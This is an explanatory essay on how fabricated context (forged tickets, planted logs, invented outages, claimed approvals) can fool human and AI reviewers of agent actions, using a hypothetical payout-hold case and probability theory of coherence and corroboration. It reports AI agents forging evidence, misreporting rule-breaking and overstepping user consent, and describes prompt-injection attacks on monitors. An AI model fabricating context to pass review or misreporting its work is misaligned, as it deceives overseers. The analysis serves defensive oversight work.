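# How fabricated context defeats AI oversight that relies on coherence

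## What it means to review an AI by whether its story fits together

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to edit files, run commands, send messages and change the settings of live systems. Companies that run agents usually have the riskier actions reviewed before they are carried out. A person or a second model reads the proposed action and the reasons and records supplied with it, then approves or blocks it. Much of this review is checking whether the action, reasons and records are consistent with each other. The check fails when someone has supplied false information that is consistent with the rest.

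### The payout hold

A hypothetical retailer pays its suppliers through an automated payout service. The service holds a payment for 48 hours if the supplier's bank details have just changed, to guard against thieves who swap in their own account number shortly before a payment is due. On a Friday afternoon, the AI agent that maintains the service asks to switch the hold off until Monday. It attaches a ticket in which the supplier-relations team complains of late payments and a log excerpt with 212 timeouts in the hold's checking step the night before. It also attaches an account of an outage last month, in which the same step froze and stopped all payouts for three hours, and a note that Dana, who leads the payments team, has approved the request.

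The reviewer can see one changed line of configuration, work out what it does, and see that the attachments are consistent with each other. The ticket explains the urgency, the log explains the fault, and the outage explains why the fault matters. But nothing on the screen establishes that supplier relations wrote the ticket, that the log lines came from the payout service, that the outage happened and had the stated cause, or that Dana approved this change and not some other one, so the reviewer takes all of this on trust. The reviewer could check these points in about half an hour by opening the ticket's edit history, querying the log store directly, finding the incident report, and calling Dana.

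Half an hour is a reasonable time to spend reviewing one change to a fraud control, but it is too long to spend on every request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of coding agents at work inside OpenAI. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, an area where the agent may act freely, and 720 asked to go outside it. At half an hour each, a person would need 360 hours to review those 720 requests. An automatic reviewer handled them instead and refused seven.

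Osmani (2026) points out in *Agentic Code Review* that code review once kept pace because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior could write it. Agents now write code faster than engineers can read it. In *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, Kerner (2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, paid for by a company that sells AI code review. In the survey, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote.

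People who have to approve every action also stop looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment on 1,053 paid testers who used the coding agent. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the command in one permission prompt with a dangerous one. Although the danger was obvious from the command itself, the testers caught it only 13.6% of the time, while an automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own code and had little to lose, so these figures may understate how well engineers would guard their own systems.

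People still check carefully when the stakes are obvious. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who returns to verifying each step by hand whenever an agent touches live infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. The payout hold deserves the same scrutiny, but whether it gets any depends on the reviewer noticing that the request is unusual, and the four attachments make it look like a routine Friday task.

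### The terms

*Coherence-based oversight* is review that accepts an action or claim because it fits the explanation, records and background shown to the reviewer. Nearly every reviewer also looks at the action itself, so review is coherence-based to the extent that the verdict depends on this fit. Coherence is the degree to which claims support one another, so claims can be consistent without being very coherent. Philosophers have long argued over when coherence is a sign of truth.

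*Context* is everything shown to a reviewer other than the thing under review, including explanations, logs, tickets, citations, identities and approvals. In the payout case, the thing under review is the one line of configuration. *Fabricated context* is false context made or placed so that a reviewer reaches a verdict the facts don't support. An *AI reviewer* is a language model used to grade, approve or flag the output or actions of an AI system.

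### How a language model reviews

A prompt turns a language model into a judge. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) writes the prompt as an instruction *I*, a question *Q* and a response *R*, so the judgment is *y* = LLM(*I*, *Q*, *R*). The judge may score a single response or pick the better of two. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general form, *ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*), where *x* is the thing being evaluated, *C* is the supplied context and *ŷ* is the verdict. *C* can include a rubric (a list of written criteria), a model answer or a partial record of what an agent did. In this basic form, the judge treats *x* and *C* as the only evidence. Newer "agentic" judges can open files, rerun code or look up documents before deciding.

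Developers use these judges to compare models, supply the reward signal for training new ones, and filter training data. Other uses are closer to the payout case. OpenAI automatically reviews every code change proposed internally. A model also reads completed sessions from OpenAI's internal coding agents and passes suspicious ones to people, as Tarre (2026) reports in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. Some AI reviewers approve or block actions before they run, a decision a person used to make.

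Designers of that last kind disagree about what the reviewer should see. The reviewer in OpenAI's *Auto-review* gets a compact transcript: the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request. It can also make read-only checks, though it rarely does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The designers removed the agent's own prose so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and removed tool outputs because hostile text tends to arrive through them. This reviewer would never see the payout agent's account of last month's outage, but it would also miss honest background. If an agent names a job to cancel that the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up.

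Even a more capable judge cannot recover a distinction that is missing from its input, unless it already knows the relevant facts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a system that retrieved three passages on the cost of adding a second floor to a house, then answered that the passages did not settle the cost. A judge shown only the answer found nothing wrong in three separate runs. When it was also shown the passages, it saw that one of them gave a price range. The paper studies missing material, but the same argument applies to forged material. If a genuine approval from Dana and an invented one would reach the judge as the same words in the same place, the judge cannot use those words to tell which one it has received, however capable it is.

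### Four forms of false context

An item has a *false origin* when it is presented as coming from a source it did not come from. Ye and colleagues tested judges by having a model invent a plausible book reference, with author, year and page number, and attaching it to the weaker of two answers without changing the answer's substance. A judge that then changes its preference has responded to the made-up reference. In the payout case, the ticket would have a false origin if a stranger had filed it under the supplier-relations team's name.

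A *planted record* is a false entry put where a reviewer expects honest ones, such as timeout lines that another program wrote into the payout service's log. People trust logs because they think of them as a by-product of events, not as something written for a reader, and a planted record exploits that trust.

An *invented history* is a false account of past events offered as a reason for acting now. Last month's outage may never have happened, or it may have had nothing to do with the hold.

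A *claimed approval*, such as Dana's note, is a false statement that someone with authority has agreed. The other attachments give the reviewer reasons to think the change is wise, and the reviewer could still weigh those reasons and find them weak. But a reviewer who believes Dana's note may feel there is no longer any need to weigh them.

Different forms of fabricated context combine easily. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) describes a case in which a coding agent caused a crash and then produced a false history of code changes, in the form of a record, that deflected the blame.

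### Three makers

An outsider can introduce a false story in the same way as a prompt injection. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines prompt injection as a third party, neither the user nor the AI, misleading a model by getting malicious instructions into the conversation. Someone posing as a supplier could start the payout case by sending the help desk a convincing complaint.

The user can also supply false context. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and must deal with customers who falsely claim that an earlier refund never arrived. At the retailer, the user might be an employee who has just replaced a supplier's bank details with their own and wants the weekend payment to go out.

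The AI under review can also fabricate context. Al Hasan and Biswas searched 16,586 problem reports from the public trackers of AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In 86 of them the agent claimed to have done or investigated something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it forged supporting evidence, such as a fake terminal log. Users chose what to report, so these counts are weak evidence of how often agents behave this way. The motive need not be malicious. Anthropic's engineers list "overeager" behaviour among the causes of dangerous actions, meaning that the agent is trying to finish the user's task but goes past what the user would allow. A model that conceals a goal of its own is a harder case because, as Trębacz and colleagues warn, it could submit a request that looks entirely benign.

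It matters who made up the story because each possible source can write to different places. The fake supplier can reach the help desk but probably not the log store. The employee controls the request and perhaps the ticket. The agent writes the explanation, chooses the excerpt and, if its permissions are loose, can edit the records as well. More than one of them can also contribute to the same story. An agent that believes the fake supplier will pass the complaint on in good faith, and the reviewer will read an accurate summary of a false complaint.

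### What falls outside the definition

The Council of Europe's *Information Disorder* distinguishes false information shared without intent to harm, false information knowingly shared to cause harm, and genuine information shared to cause harm. Fabricated context belongs in the second category because it is knowingly false, though it is meant to make a reviewer reach the wrong verdict, and any harm may be incidental.

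Honest error lacks that purpose. An engineer who misdiagnosed last month's outage and wrote up the wrong cause has given every later reviewer false context, which may mislead them just as badly. But the engineer had no reason to make the log and the ticket agree with the mistake, so contradictions tend to remain for someone to find.

Hallucination, the production of false statements by a language model with no purpose behind them, is harder to distinguish from fabrication, because it is unclear what purpose means for a model. Al Hasan and Biswas use "deception" and "fabrication" to describe patterns in the output and make no claim about intent. One workable test is whether the falsehoods appear where a verdict depends on them. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, examined 894 changes that four older commercial models made to customer records in simulated service work. The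 agent told the customer something false that made the change look permitted before 26% of the 227 changes that broke the rules, and before none of the 667 permitted changes. One such false statement was that a booking was less than 24 hours old.

That suggests purpose but doesn't prove it, because an agent that had simply got the booking date wrong would also break the rule, and a permitted change needs no false excuse. Another experiment in the same paper gives stronger evidence. The agents had already read the fact that made the action forbidden, but some acted anyway and then asked for permission as though they hadn't yet acted. Their final reports were false 70% of the time, compared with 8% for violations without such a request. Showing the agents the true activity log lowered the rate of false reports in these cases only from 80% to 71%, so missing information can't explain much of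 the false reporting.

Selective evidence is true but misleading. If the hold ran two million checks on Thursday night and 212 timed out, an excerpt showing only those 212 contains no false lines. It therefore falls outside the definition of fabricated context, although it can do the same damage.

Hidden instructions also differ from false stories, because they order a model to do something rather than persuade it that something is true. Some early prompt injections were simply orders to visiting AI agents inserted into a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed them. Such orders fail against a model that never treats what it reads as instructions. A false story still works on that model, because the model is doing its job properly when it reads the evidence and draws the natural conclusion. Real attacks increasingly combine the two. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that told an assistant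 to forward an employee's details, referred to a meeting the previous Thursday, and said the assistant had "full authorization". It worked half the time in testing. OpenAI thinks filtering out such messages poses the same problem as detecting a lie, often without the necessary background.

In a harder case, the 212 timeouts are real. The payout service wrote them at 2:10 a.m. on Friday, and anyone who queries the log store will find them. The agent says they show the hold failing. In fact, a backup running at that hour slowed every query to the database, and the agent has already read about the backup in the job schedule.

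Here the log entry is genuine, but the explanation is fabricated context that leads the reviewer to a verdict the facts don't support. A conscientious reviewer would probably authenticate the log first, find that it is genuine, and become more confident of something untrue. It is better to check whether the log entry supports the explanation. The same lines would appear if the hold were working perfectly, so they are almost no evidence about the hold.

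Small changes to the case would change how it is classified. If the agent had not read the schedule and had guessed wrong, it would have made an honest error. If it had pasted the lines and left the reviewer to draw the conclusion, it would have presented selective evidence. If the lines had come from a different night and the agent had dated them to Friday, it would have given them a false origin.

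Approvals raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's reviewer let through 17% of a small set of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses its engineers examined, it had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the existing history. The request was real but didn't cover a force-push. If the agent had told a reviewer that it did, knowing otherwise, that would have been a claimed approval. But a reviewer that reads the request too broadly on its own has made its own mistake, which no test for forgery will catch.

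## When coherence is a sign of truth

A reviewer who approves the payout change because its four attachments agree with each other is relying on an argument like this:

1. The items fit together.
2. They would be unlikely to fit together if they were false.
3. So they are probably true.

The reviewer can check the first premise by reading the attachments. The second is about how the attachments came to exist, which the reviewer can't settle by reading them. The second premise is plausible when errors are honest mistakes, because those tend to leave contradictions. But someone who writes the ticket, the log lines and the outage story together can make them all agree, so the first premise holds while the second fails.

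Suppose, using invented numbers, that a reviewer receives 10,000 requests, of which 9,000 have true attachments, 900 contain an honest mistake and 100 are fabricated. True attachments fit together 80% of the time, since real records are untidy. Mistaken ones fit 10% of the time and fabricated ones 95%, though that last figure would be lower if consistent stories were harder to invent. A reviewer who approves whatever fits will approve 7,200 true requests, 90 mistaken ones and 95 fabricated ones. Requests with false attachments fall from 10% of those submitted to 2.5% of those approved, which gives the reviewer good reason to think the check works, even though it stopped only 5 of the 100 fabrications.

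The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Here a good fit occurs in 80% of true requests and 18.5% of false ones, for a ratio of about 4.3. A good fit is therefore evidence that a request is true, but nearly all of its value as evidence comes from catching honest mistakes.

### Lewis's witnesses

The American philosopher C. I. Lewis gave the classic defence of the second premise in 1946. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* quotes, he imagines several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. One report alone may do little to confirm the story. But false witnesses have a huge number of stories to choose from, so it would be a remarkable accident if several chose the same one. Lewis compares this to repeatedly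 drawing a marble from a very large lot and getting the single white one every time.

Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten equally likely suspects, one of whom is Smith. Suppose each witness names the real culprit only 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. Such a witness has a 20% chance of naming Smith if he is guilty and about a 9% chance if he is not, a likelihood ratio of 2.25. One report against Smith raises the probability of his guilt from 10% to 20%. Three matching reports raise it to 56%, and five raise it to 86%, even though each witness is wrong 80% of the time.

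This depends on the statements being independent. If one person wrote all five, the last four add no evidence. *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* (Olsson, 2002) reports that Lewis thought it absurd that unreliable reporters could serve the truth by meeting to adjust their stories until they matched.

Unlike the reports of Lewis's witnesses, the payout attachments don't all have the same content. They are more like the reports in Olsson's example, where three dubious witnesses to a robbery report that John was at the scene, that he owns a gun, and that he paid a large sum into his bank account soon afterwards. Lewis's definition of coherence, which he called "congruence", also covers such cases. A set of statements is coherent if each one becomes more probable when we assume the rest.

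### BonJour and the coherent novel

Lewis thought coherence could only amplify credibility that the reports already had. Laurence BonJour gave coherence a larger role in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985), which defends *coherentism*. On this view, a belief is justified because it belongs to a coherent system, and no belief serves as a foundation for the others. His criteria for coherence include logical consistency, many strong inferential links between beliefs, and few unexplained anomalies. A reviewer reading a ticket and its attachments probably looks for much the same things.

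The traditional objection is that a consistent fiction has all of these marks. Lewis himself said that a novel's coherence is no evidence that it is fact, however detailed the novel is, and Olsson adds that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. More than one coherent story is also possible. Another agent could give the retailer four attachments in which the hold works perfectly and a nightly backup explains the timeouts. Both sets would be internally consistent and at least one would be false, so the reviewer couldn't use internal consistency to decide which to believe.

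Most coherentists answer by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience. BonJour calls these "cognitively spontaneous" beliefs, which arise without inference, as when someone looks up and finds themselves believing that a cup is on the table. A coherent system has to include many of them, along with the belief that they are largely reliable. This connects the system to the world, though critics suspect that the connection then provides most of the justification and coherence provides little.

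BonJour also said that Lewis's witnesses need no credibility of their own, as long as they are independent. On the usual reading of "no credibility", this is provably wrong. Let *A* be the claim and *E*₁ and *E*₂ two reports of it. Suppose neither report alone changes the probability of *A*, so *P*(*A* | *E*₁) = *P*(*A* | *E*₂) = *P*(*A*). Suppose also that, once we know whether *A* is true, learning of one report doesn't change the probability of the other. By the first assumption, each report is equally probable whether *A* is true or false. By the second, the same holds for the pair, so *P*(*A* | *E*₁, *E*₂) = *P*(*A*). If twenty witnesses who name suspects at random all named Smith, the probability of Smith's guilt would stay at 10%.

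### The impossibility results

Perhaps Lewis's more modest position still holds: if sources are independent and somewhat reliable, a more coherent set of reports is always more likely to be true, other things being equal.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield made an early argument against treating coherence as a sign of truth, using a detective story that Olsson retells in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2018). Several witnesses saw Mr. Dunnit commit a murder, but another credible witness saw him two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. The enlarged story is more coherent because a twin explains the conflicting testimony. But it also contains more claims, so it is less likely that all of them are true.

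Luc Bovens and Olsson identified the flaw in this argument. A detective should ask how probable the story is given all the reports. If the extra claim has its own report, the longer story can be more probable than the shorter one was before that report came in. Their rebuttal doesn't apply when someone invents the extra claim. If the payout agent adds last month's outage to explain why the timeouts matter, and would have added it whether or not it happened, the story becomes more coherent but less likely to be true as a whole.

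Bovens and Stephan Hartmann then proved a more general result, first published in 2003. The version in Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, starts from *n* sources, each of which reports one proposition. The sources are independent, in the sense that each report depends only on whether its own proposition is true and not on other facts or other reports. They are partly reliable, so a source is more likely to report a proposition if it is true than if it is false, but sometimes reports false ones. And they are all equally reliable. It follows that

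*P*(*I*₁, …, *I*ₙ | *R*₁, …, *R*ₙ) = *a*₀ / (*a*₀ + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₙ*x*ⁿ), where *x* = 1 − *r*.

*I*₁ to *I*ₙ are the propositions and *R*₁ to *R*ₙ are the reports that they are true, so the left side is the probability that all the propositions are true, given the reports. Each *a*ₖ is the probability, before any reports, that exactly *k* of the propositions are false. So *a*₀ is the prior probability that they are all true, and the *a*'s sum to 1. *x* is the probability that a source reports its proposition if the proposition is false, divided by the probability that the source reports it if it is true (the inverse of the likelihood ratio). The reliability *r* runs from 0, for a source whose reports have no connection with the facts, to 1, for a source that never reports a falsehood.

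Two hypothetical requests, A and B, each rest on three claims from three separate sources. The prior probabilities below come from Bovens and Hartmann. With *r* = 0.9, *x* is 0.1 and a report is ten times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false.

| False claims (*k*) | Prior, A | Prior, B | *x*ᵏ | Product, A | Product, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05000 | 0.05000 |
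| 1 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.03000 | 0.02000 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.00100 | 0.00700 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.00055 | 0.00005 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | 0.08155 | 0.07705 |

A simple measure of coherence is relative overlap, the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. This is 0.05/0.45, or 0.11, for A and 0.05/0.95, or 0.05, for B. Tomoji Shogenji's measure divides the probability that all the claims are true by what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If the three claims within each request are equally probable, this gives about 2.2 for A and 0.7 for B. A is more coherent on both measures, and B's Shogenji value is below 1, which means its claims tend to exclude each other.

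Yet the probability that everything is true is 0.05/0.08155, or 61%, for A, and 0.05/0.07705, or 65%, for B. With sources this reliable, two or three of them are very unlikely to be wrong, so the main alternative to everything being true is that exactly one thing is false. That case had a higher prior probability in A than in B, and overlap is a poor guide to how probable it is.

If *r* falls to 0.5, several errors at once become a serious possibility, and the order reverses, with A at 17% and B at 15%. This reversal rules out every measure that depends only on the probabilities of the claims, not just these two, because such a measure must rank A and B the same way however reliable the sources are. Ranking A higher is wrong at *r* = 0.9, ranking B higher is wrong at *r* = 0.5, and ranking them equal fails Bovens and Hartmann's test, which requires equally coherent sets to be equally probable.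 A and B have equally reliable sources and the same prior probability of being wholly true, so neither factor can explain why one set ends up more probable than the other.

Olsson proved a separate theorem in 2005 about two witnesses who say the same thing. Each witness either tells the truth or picks an answer at random. Olsson fixes the initial probability that a witness is reliable and lets the prior probability of the statement vary. He shows that any measure of coherence that doesn't score all such cases the same will sometimes give a higher score to the case where the statement is less likely to be true.

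The two theorems rule out treating a coherence score as a stand-in for probability, as a reviewer would do by ranking requests by how coherent their attachments are and approving those at the top. Neither theorem shows that coherence usually misleads. The gap in the example is four percentage points, and it took carefully chosen numbers to produce it.

### Three replies

Meijs and Douven (2006), in *On the alleged impossibility of coherence*, offer five ways to defend coherence against Bovens and Hartmann. One is to point out that Bovens and Hartmann refute a stronger thesis than coherentists need. Coherentists only have to hold that more coherent sets are more probable, and can call sets like A and B equally coherent. Meijs and Douven admit that this doesn't answer every case. Three unrelated claims (this chair is brown, electrons are negatively charged, today is Thursday) can be more probable,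 at some levels of reliability, than three claims about a crow that support each other, even when both sets have the same prior probability of being wholly true.

Meijs and Douven put more hope in changing what "other things being equal" covers. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the prior probability that all the claims are true together, whereas Meijs and Douven suggest holding fixed the prior probability of each individual claim. The example above would then no longer count as a counterexample, because the claims in A have an average prior probability of 0.28 and those in B 0.42. They knew of no counterexample under the new condition, but had no proof that none exists. Olsson objects to such conditions because fixing these probabilities also restricts how coherent a set can be. Meijs and Douven see no reason why that should matter, as long as coherence can still vary widely.

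They also suggest redefining reliability, or applying coherence to propositions without any reports. Their last suggestion, the most interesting for review, is that our judgments of coherence may help set our probabilities, and that we may live in a world where what seems coherent to us tends to be true. They leave open whether we do, and define this tendency relative to a person and a domain of propositions. An engineer's sense of coherence could therefore be a good guide to tickets written by honest colleagues but a bad one to tickets written to appeal to that sense.

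Roche accepts the mathematics of the proof that coherence can't create credibility from nothing, but questions what it says about coherentism. With ten suspects, a witness who has no credibility in the proof's sense is nine times as likely to be a habitual liar as a truth-teller, because a liar can name any of nine innocent suspects. Roche thinks it unreasonable to demand that coherence work under such conditions. He considers it fairer to assume ignorance, where each witness is as likely to be a truth-teller as a liar. One report against Smith then raises the probability of guilt from 10% to 50%, and a second independent report raises it to 90%.

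Roche thinks this is what BonJour had in mind. On his reading, a report lacks credibility when it leaves the claim no more likely than not to be true, even if it has raised the claim's probability a good deal. Olsson replies that a report that raises the probability already has some credibility before anyone considers coherence, and that this was always Lewis's position. For a reviewer, the disagreement matters less than the requirement that the witnesses be independent, which Roche sets aside in a footnote. His argument shows that matching reports from sources of unknown quality can be strong evidence, but a reviewer can't rely on it if the sources may have colluded.

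Michael Huemer published an early version of the same proof in 1997 and took it to refute the coherence theory, as he recalls in *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*. He now thinks that was a mistake and proposes weaker conditions. He replaces the condition that a single report be worthless with the condition that it be worthless when the second witness does not back it up, so that *P*(*A* | *E*₁, not-*E*₂) = *P*(*A*). He also drops full independence and requires only that, given the first report, the second be more probable if *A* is true than if it is false.

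Coherence can raise probability under these conditions. Suppose the probability that both witnesses report *A* is 0.4 if *A* is true and 0.1 if it is false, while the probability that only the first reports it is 0.1 in either case. A report from the first witness alone is then no evidence either way, but a matching pair has a likelihood ratio of 4. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Huemer has shown only that his conditions allow coherence to add support, not that they guarantee it. It also describes giving up the standard definition of independence, which statisticians and computer scientists use everywhere, as a serious drawback.

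### What counts as evidence

Olsson's encyclopedia entry, revised in September 2025, records no agreement on how to measure coherence or on which reply to the impossibility results succeeds. Some philosophers accept the results and look for a weaker connection between coherence and truth. Angere (2008), in *Coherence as a heuristic*, treats coherence as a rule of thumb. His simulations suggest that, for almost all the established measures, higher coherence usually comes with higher probability. That is reassuring when nobody has selected the cases to mislead, but a fabricator will choose one of the exceptions.

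Lydia McGrew proposes asking whether the reports together raise the probability of some further hypothesis, with each report contributing, rather than whether they cohere with each other. This suits review well, since the reviewer's hypothesis is that the change is safe. The 212 timeouts make that hypothesis barely more probable, however well they match the ticket.

Despite the disagreements, the standard framework does supply conditions under which matching reports of a claim are certain to be evidence for it:

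1. The claim is neither certain nor impossible beforehand.
2. Each source is more likely to make its report if the claim is true than if it is false.
3. Given the truth or falsity of the claim, one source's report doesn't change the probability of another's.

Together these conditions guarantee that two matching reports support the claim more than either does alone. They aren't necessary, since Olsson notes that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of agreement without cancelling it. They also don't determine how probable the claim ends up, which depends on its prior probability and on how reliable the sources are. When the reports make different claims, as the payout attachments do, the Bovens and Hartmann formula applies. Under its assumptions, the reports raise the probability that all the claims are true, whether or not the claims cohere. How well the claims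 cohere affects the size of the increase, but no single score captures this effect.

A reviewer who can't establish the second and third conditions has to use a more general one. A good fit is evidence of truth exactly when it is more probable if the items are true than if they are false, counting every way they could be false, including fabrication. In the hypothetical queue at the start of this section, one in ten false requests was fabricated, and the likelihood ratio was 4.3. If the reviewer asked for so many attachments that honest mistakes never fitted, and the other figures stayed the same, the ratio would rise to 8.4. It could go no higher, because the fabricated requests would still fit 95% of the time.

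If half of the false requests were fabricated, the original ratio would fall to 1.5, and if more than about 82% were, a good fit would count against a request. This share probably varies by type of request. A false request to correct a typo is nearly always a mistake, but a false request to switch off a fraud control over a weekend has a fair chance of being a lie, so a good fit is much weaker evidence for the second request.

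## Corroboration and the independence of sources

A reviewer who doubts Dana's note can ask someone else. *Corroboration* is the support a claim gains when a further source reports it, and the likelihood ratio measures that support. If *A* is the claim and a report *E*₁ has already come in, a further report *E*₂ multiplies the odds of *A* by

*P*(*E*₂ | *A*, *E*₁) / *P*(*E*₂ | not-*A*, *E*₁).

Both probabilities are conditional on *E*₁ because the reviewer has already read it. If the two sources are independent, *E*₁ drops out, and the reviewer can multiply their separate ratios. But if the second source copies whatever the first one reports, *E*₂ follows from *E*₁ whether or not *A* is true, so the ratio is 1 and the second report adds no evidence about *A*.

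In section 265 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines someone buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it reports is true. A second copy corroborates only that nobody misprinted or altered the first. Similarly, a reviewer who opens the supplier-relations ticket in the tracker and finds the wording the agent pasted learns that the agent copied it accurately, but still doesn't know whether any supplier was paid late.

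### One author behind several confirmations

Suppose the retailer's agent has run an odd command on the payments database, and a reviewer wants to know whether it was an authorised repair. Only 1% of commands this odd are. The reviewer can ask the on-call engineer, the database team and other colleagues. Each of them confirms the repair with probability 0.9 if it was authorised and 0.1 if it was not. (All these numbers are invented.)

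One confirmation has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1, or 9. Three independent confirmations have a ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. They raise the odds of an authorised repair from 1 to 99 to 729 to 99, a probability of about 88%.

Now add a 5% chance that one author wrote all the confirmations and would have written them regardless of the truth. The author might have used several colleagues' accounts, or invented reviewers who endorse one another. For *n* confirmations, the likelihood ratio becomes

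(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9ⁿ) / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1ⁿ).

The top line gives the probability of getting *n* confirmations if the repair was authorised. Either the author wrote them all, or there was no such author and *n* honest sources all confirmed. The bottom line gives the probability of getting *n* confirmations if the command was unauthorised.

| Confirmations | Ratio, independent sources | Probability authorised | Ratio, 5% chance of one author | Probability authorised |
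|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8% | 6.2 | 6% |
| 2 | 81 | 45% | 13.8 | 12% |
| 3 | 729 | 88% | 14.6 | 13% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 99.8% | 12.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | over 99.99% | 7.6 | 7% |

A small doubt about whether the sources share an author lowers the probability that the repair was authorised, given three confirmations, from 88% to 13%. However many sources agree, the formula's denominator can't fall below 0.05 and its numerator can't exceed 1, so the ratio can't exceed 20. Even if the honest sources were perfectly accurate, the probability that the repair was authorised would stay below 17%. Three confirmations would make authorisation as likely as not only if the chance of a common author were below about 0.6%.

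After the third confirmation, each further one lowers confidence that the command was authorised. The chance that three honest sources would all wrongly confirm an unauthorised command is already 1 in 1,000, so a fourth confirmation does little more to rule out honest error. But honest sources sometimes fail to confirm a real repair, whereas one person fabricating all the sources never does. Ten honest sources would all confirm an authorised repair only 35% of the time. The probability that one person wrote all the confirmations therefore rises with their number, from 33% after one to 86% after three and 94% after ten. If honest sources always confirmed real repairs, the likelihood ratio in favour of authorisation would rise towards 20 and not fall.

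A denial can make the claim more likely for the same reason. On these assumptions, the probability that the repair happened is 12% with four confirmations but 45% with three confirmations and one denial, because a forger who wrote all four statements would not have included a denial. A forger who had done this calculation would include one, and the denial would then lose much of its value as evidence.

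The assumption so far has been that a common author is equally likely whether or not the repair was authorised. This favours the claim of authorisation, since people with real authorisation rarely need to forge it. Suppose instead that one author writes all the confirmations for 1% of authorised repairs and 20% of unauthorised commands. Three confirmations then have a ratio of only 3.6, and ten have a ratio of 1.8. From the sixteenth onwards the ratio is below 1, so unanimous agreement counts against the claim. As the number of confirmations grows, the ratio approaches 0.01/0.20, or 1 in 20, because separate sources would almost never all agree and a common author becomes the only likely explanation.

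In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyse this effect for any system with a "hidden failure state", a rare fault that pushes all the measurements the same way. One of their examples is a police line-up, for which they use experiments where witnesses failed 48% of the time to identify a culprit who was present. They estimate that witnesses pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. They then add a small chance that the line-up is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out. In a biased line-up, each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not.

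If a suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent and 1% of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence than three. Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in the Talmud. The Sanhedrin, which tried ordinary capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty. Their model supports the rule, although they chose the strength of the bias arbitrarily and real judges talk to each other.

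In another example from the same paper, an adversary supplies a number and a program tests whether it is prime. Each round of a standard test wrongly accepts a non-prime at most a quarter of the time, so 64 rounds should reduce the risk of accepting one to at most 1 in 2¹²⁸. But over a month there is a chance of about 2.6 in 10 trillion that a memory error makes the program accept every number, and extra rounds can't reduce the risk below that. Error-correcting memory can, because it makes this fault rarer. Similarly, a reviewer who has three confirmations would gain more from ruling out a common author than from collecting a fourth.

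### The Hitler diaries

In April 1983 the German magazine *Stern* announced that it had Hitler's diaries, some sixty volumes that its reporter Gerd Heidemann had obtained from a dealer named Konrad Kujau. Handwriting experts consulted by *Stern*, including a former head of forensics at the Zurich police and the American document examiner Ordway Hilton, had already judged the writing to be Hitler's. But their comparison samples included papers from Heidemann's own collection that Kujau had also forged. Hilton had no doubt that the same person had written both the sample and the page he was examining, and he was right, because Kujau had written both.

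A handwriting match is strong evidence of authenticity when the sample is genuine. These samples would have matched even if Kujau had forged the diaries, so a match was almost no evidence against forgery. A second expert using the same samples could confirm the first expert's judgment that the handwriting matched, but not that the diaries were authentic.

Tests of the materials exposed the fraud less than two weeks after the announcement. The paper contained a whitening agent that manufacturers adopted only after the war, and the bindings contained polyester. Kujau could imitate Hitler's handwriting well enough to supply both the diaries and the samples, but the chemists knew independently of him when these materials came into use.

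The text had a common author problem too. Kujau had copied much of it from Max Domarus's published collection of Hitler's speeches and proclamations, so the diaries agreed with the historical record. He had also copied some of Domarus's mistakes. Shared mistakes are much better evidence of copying than shared truths, because independent historians, like Lewis's false witnesses, would seldom make the same mistakes.

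### Does varied evidence confirm more?

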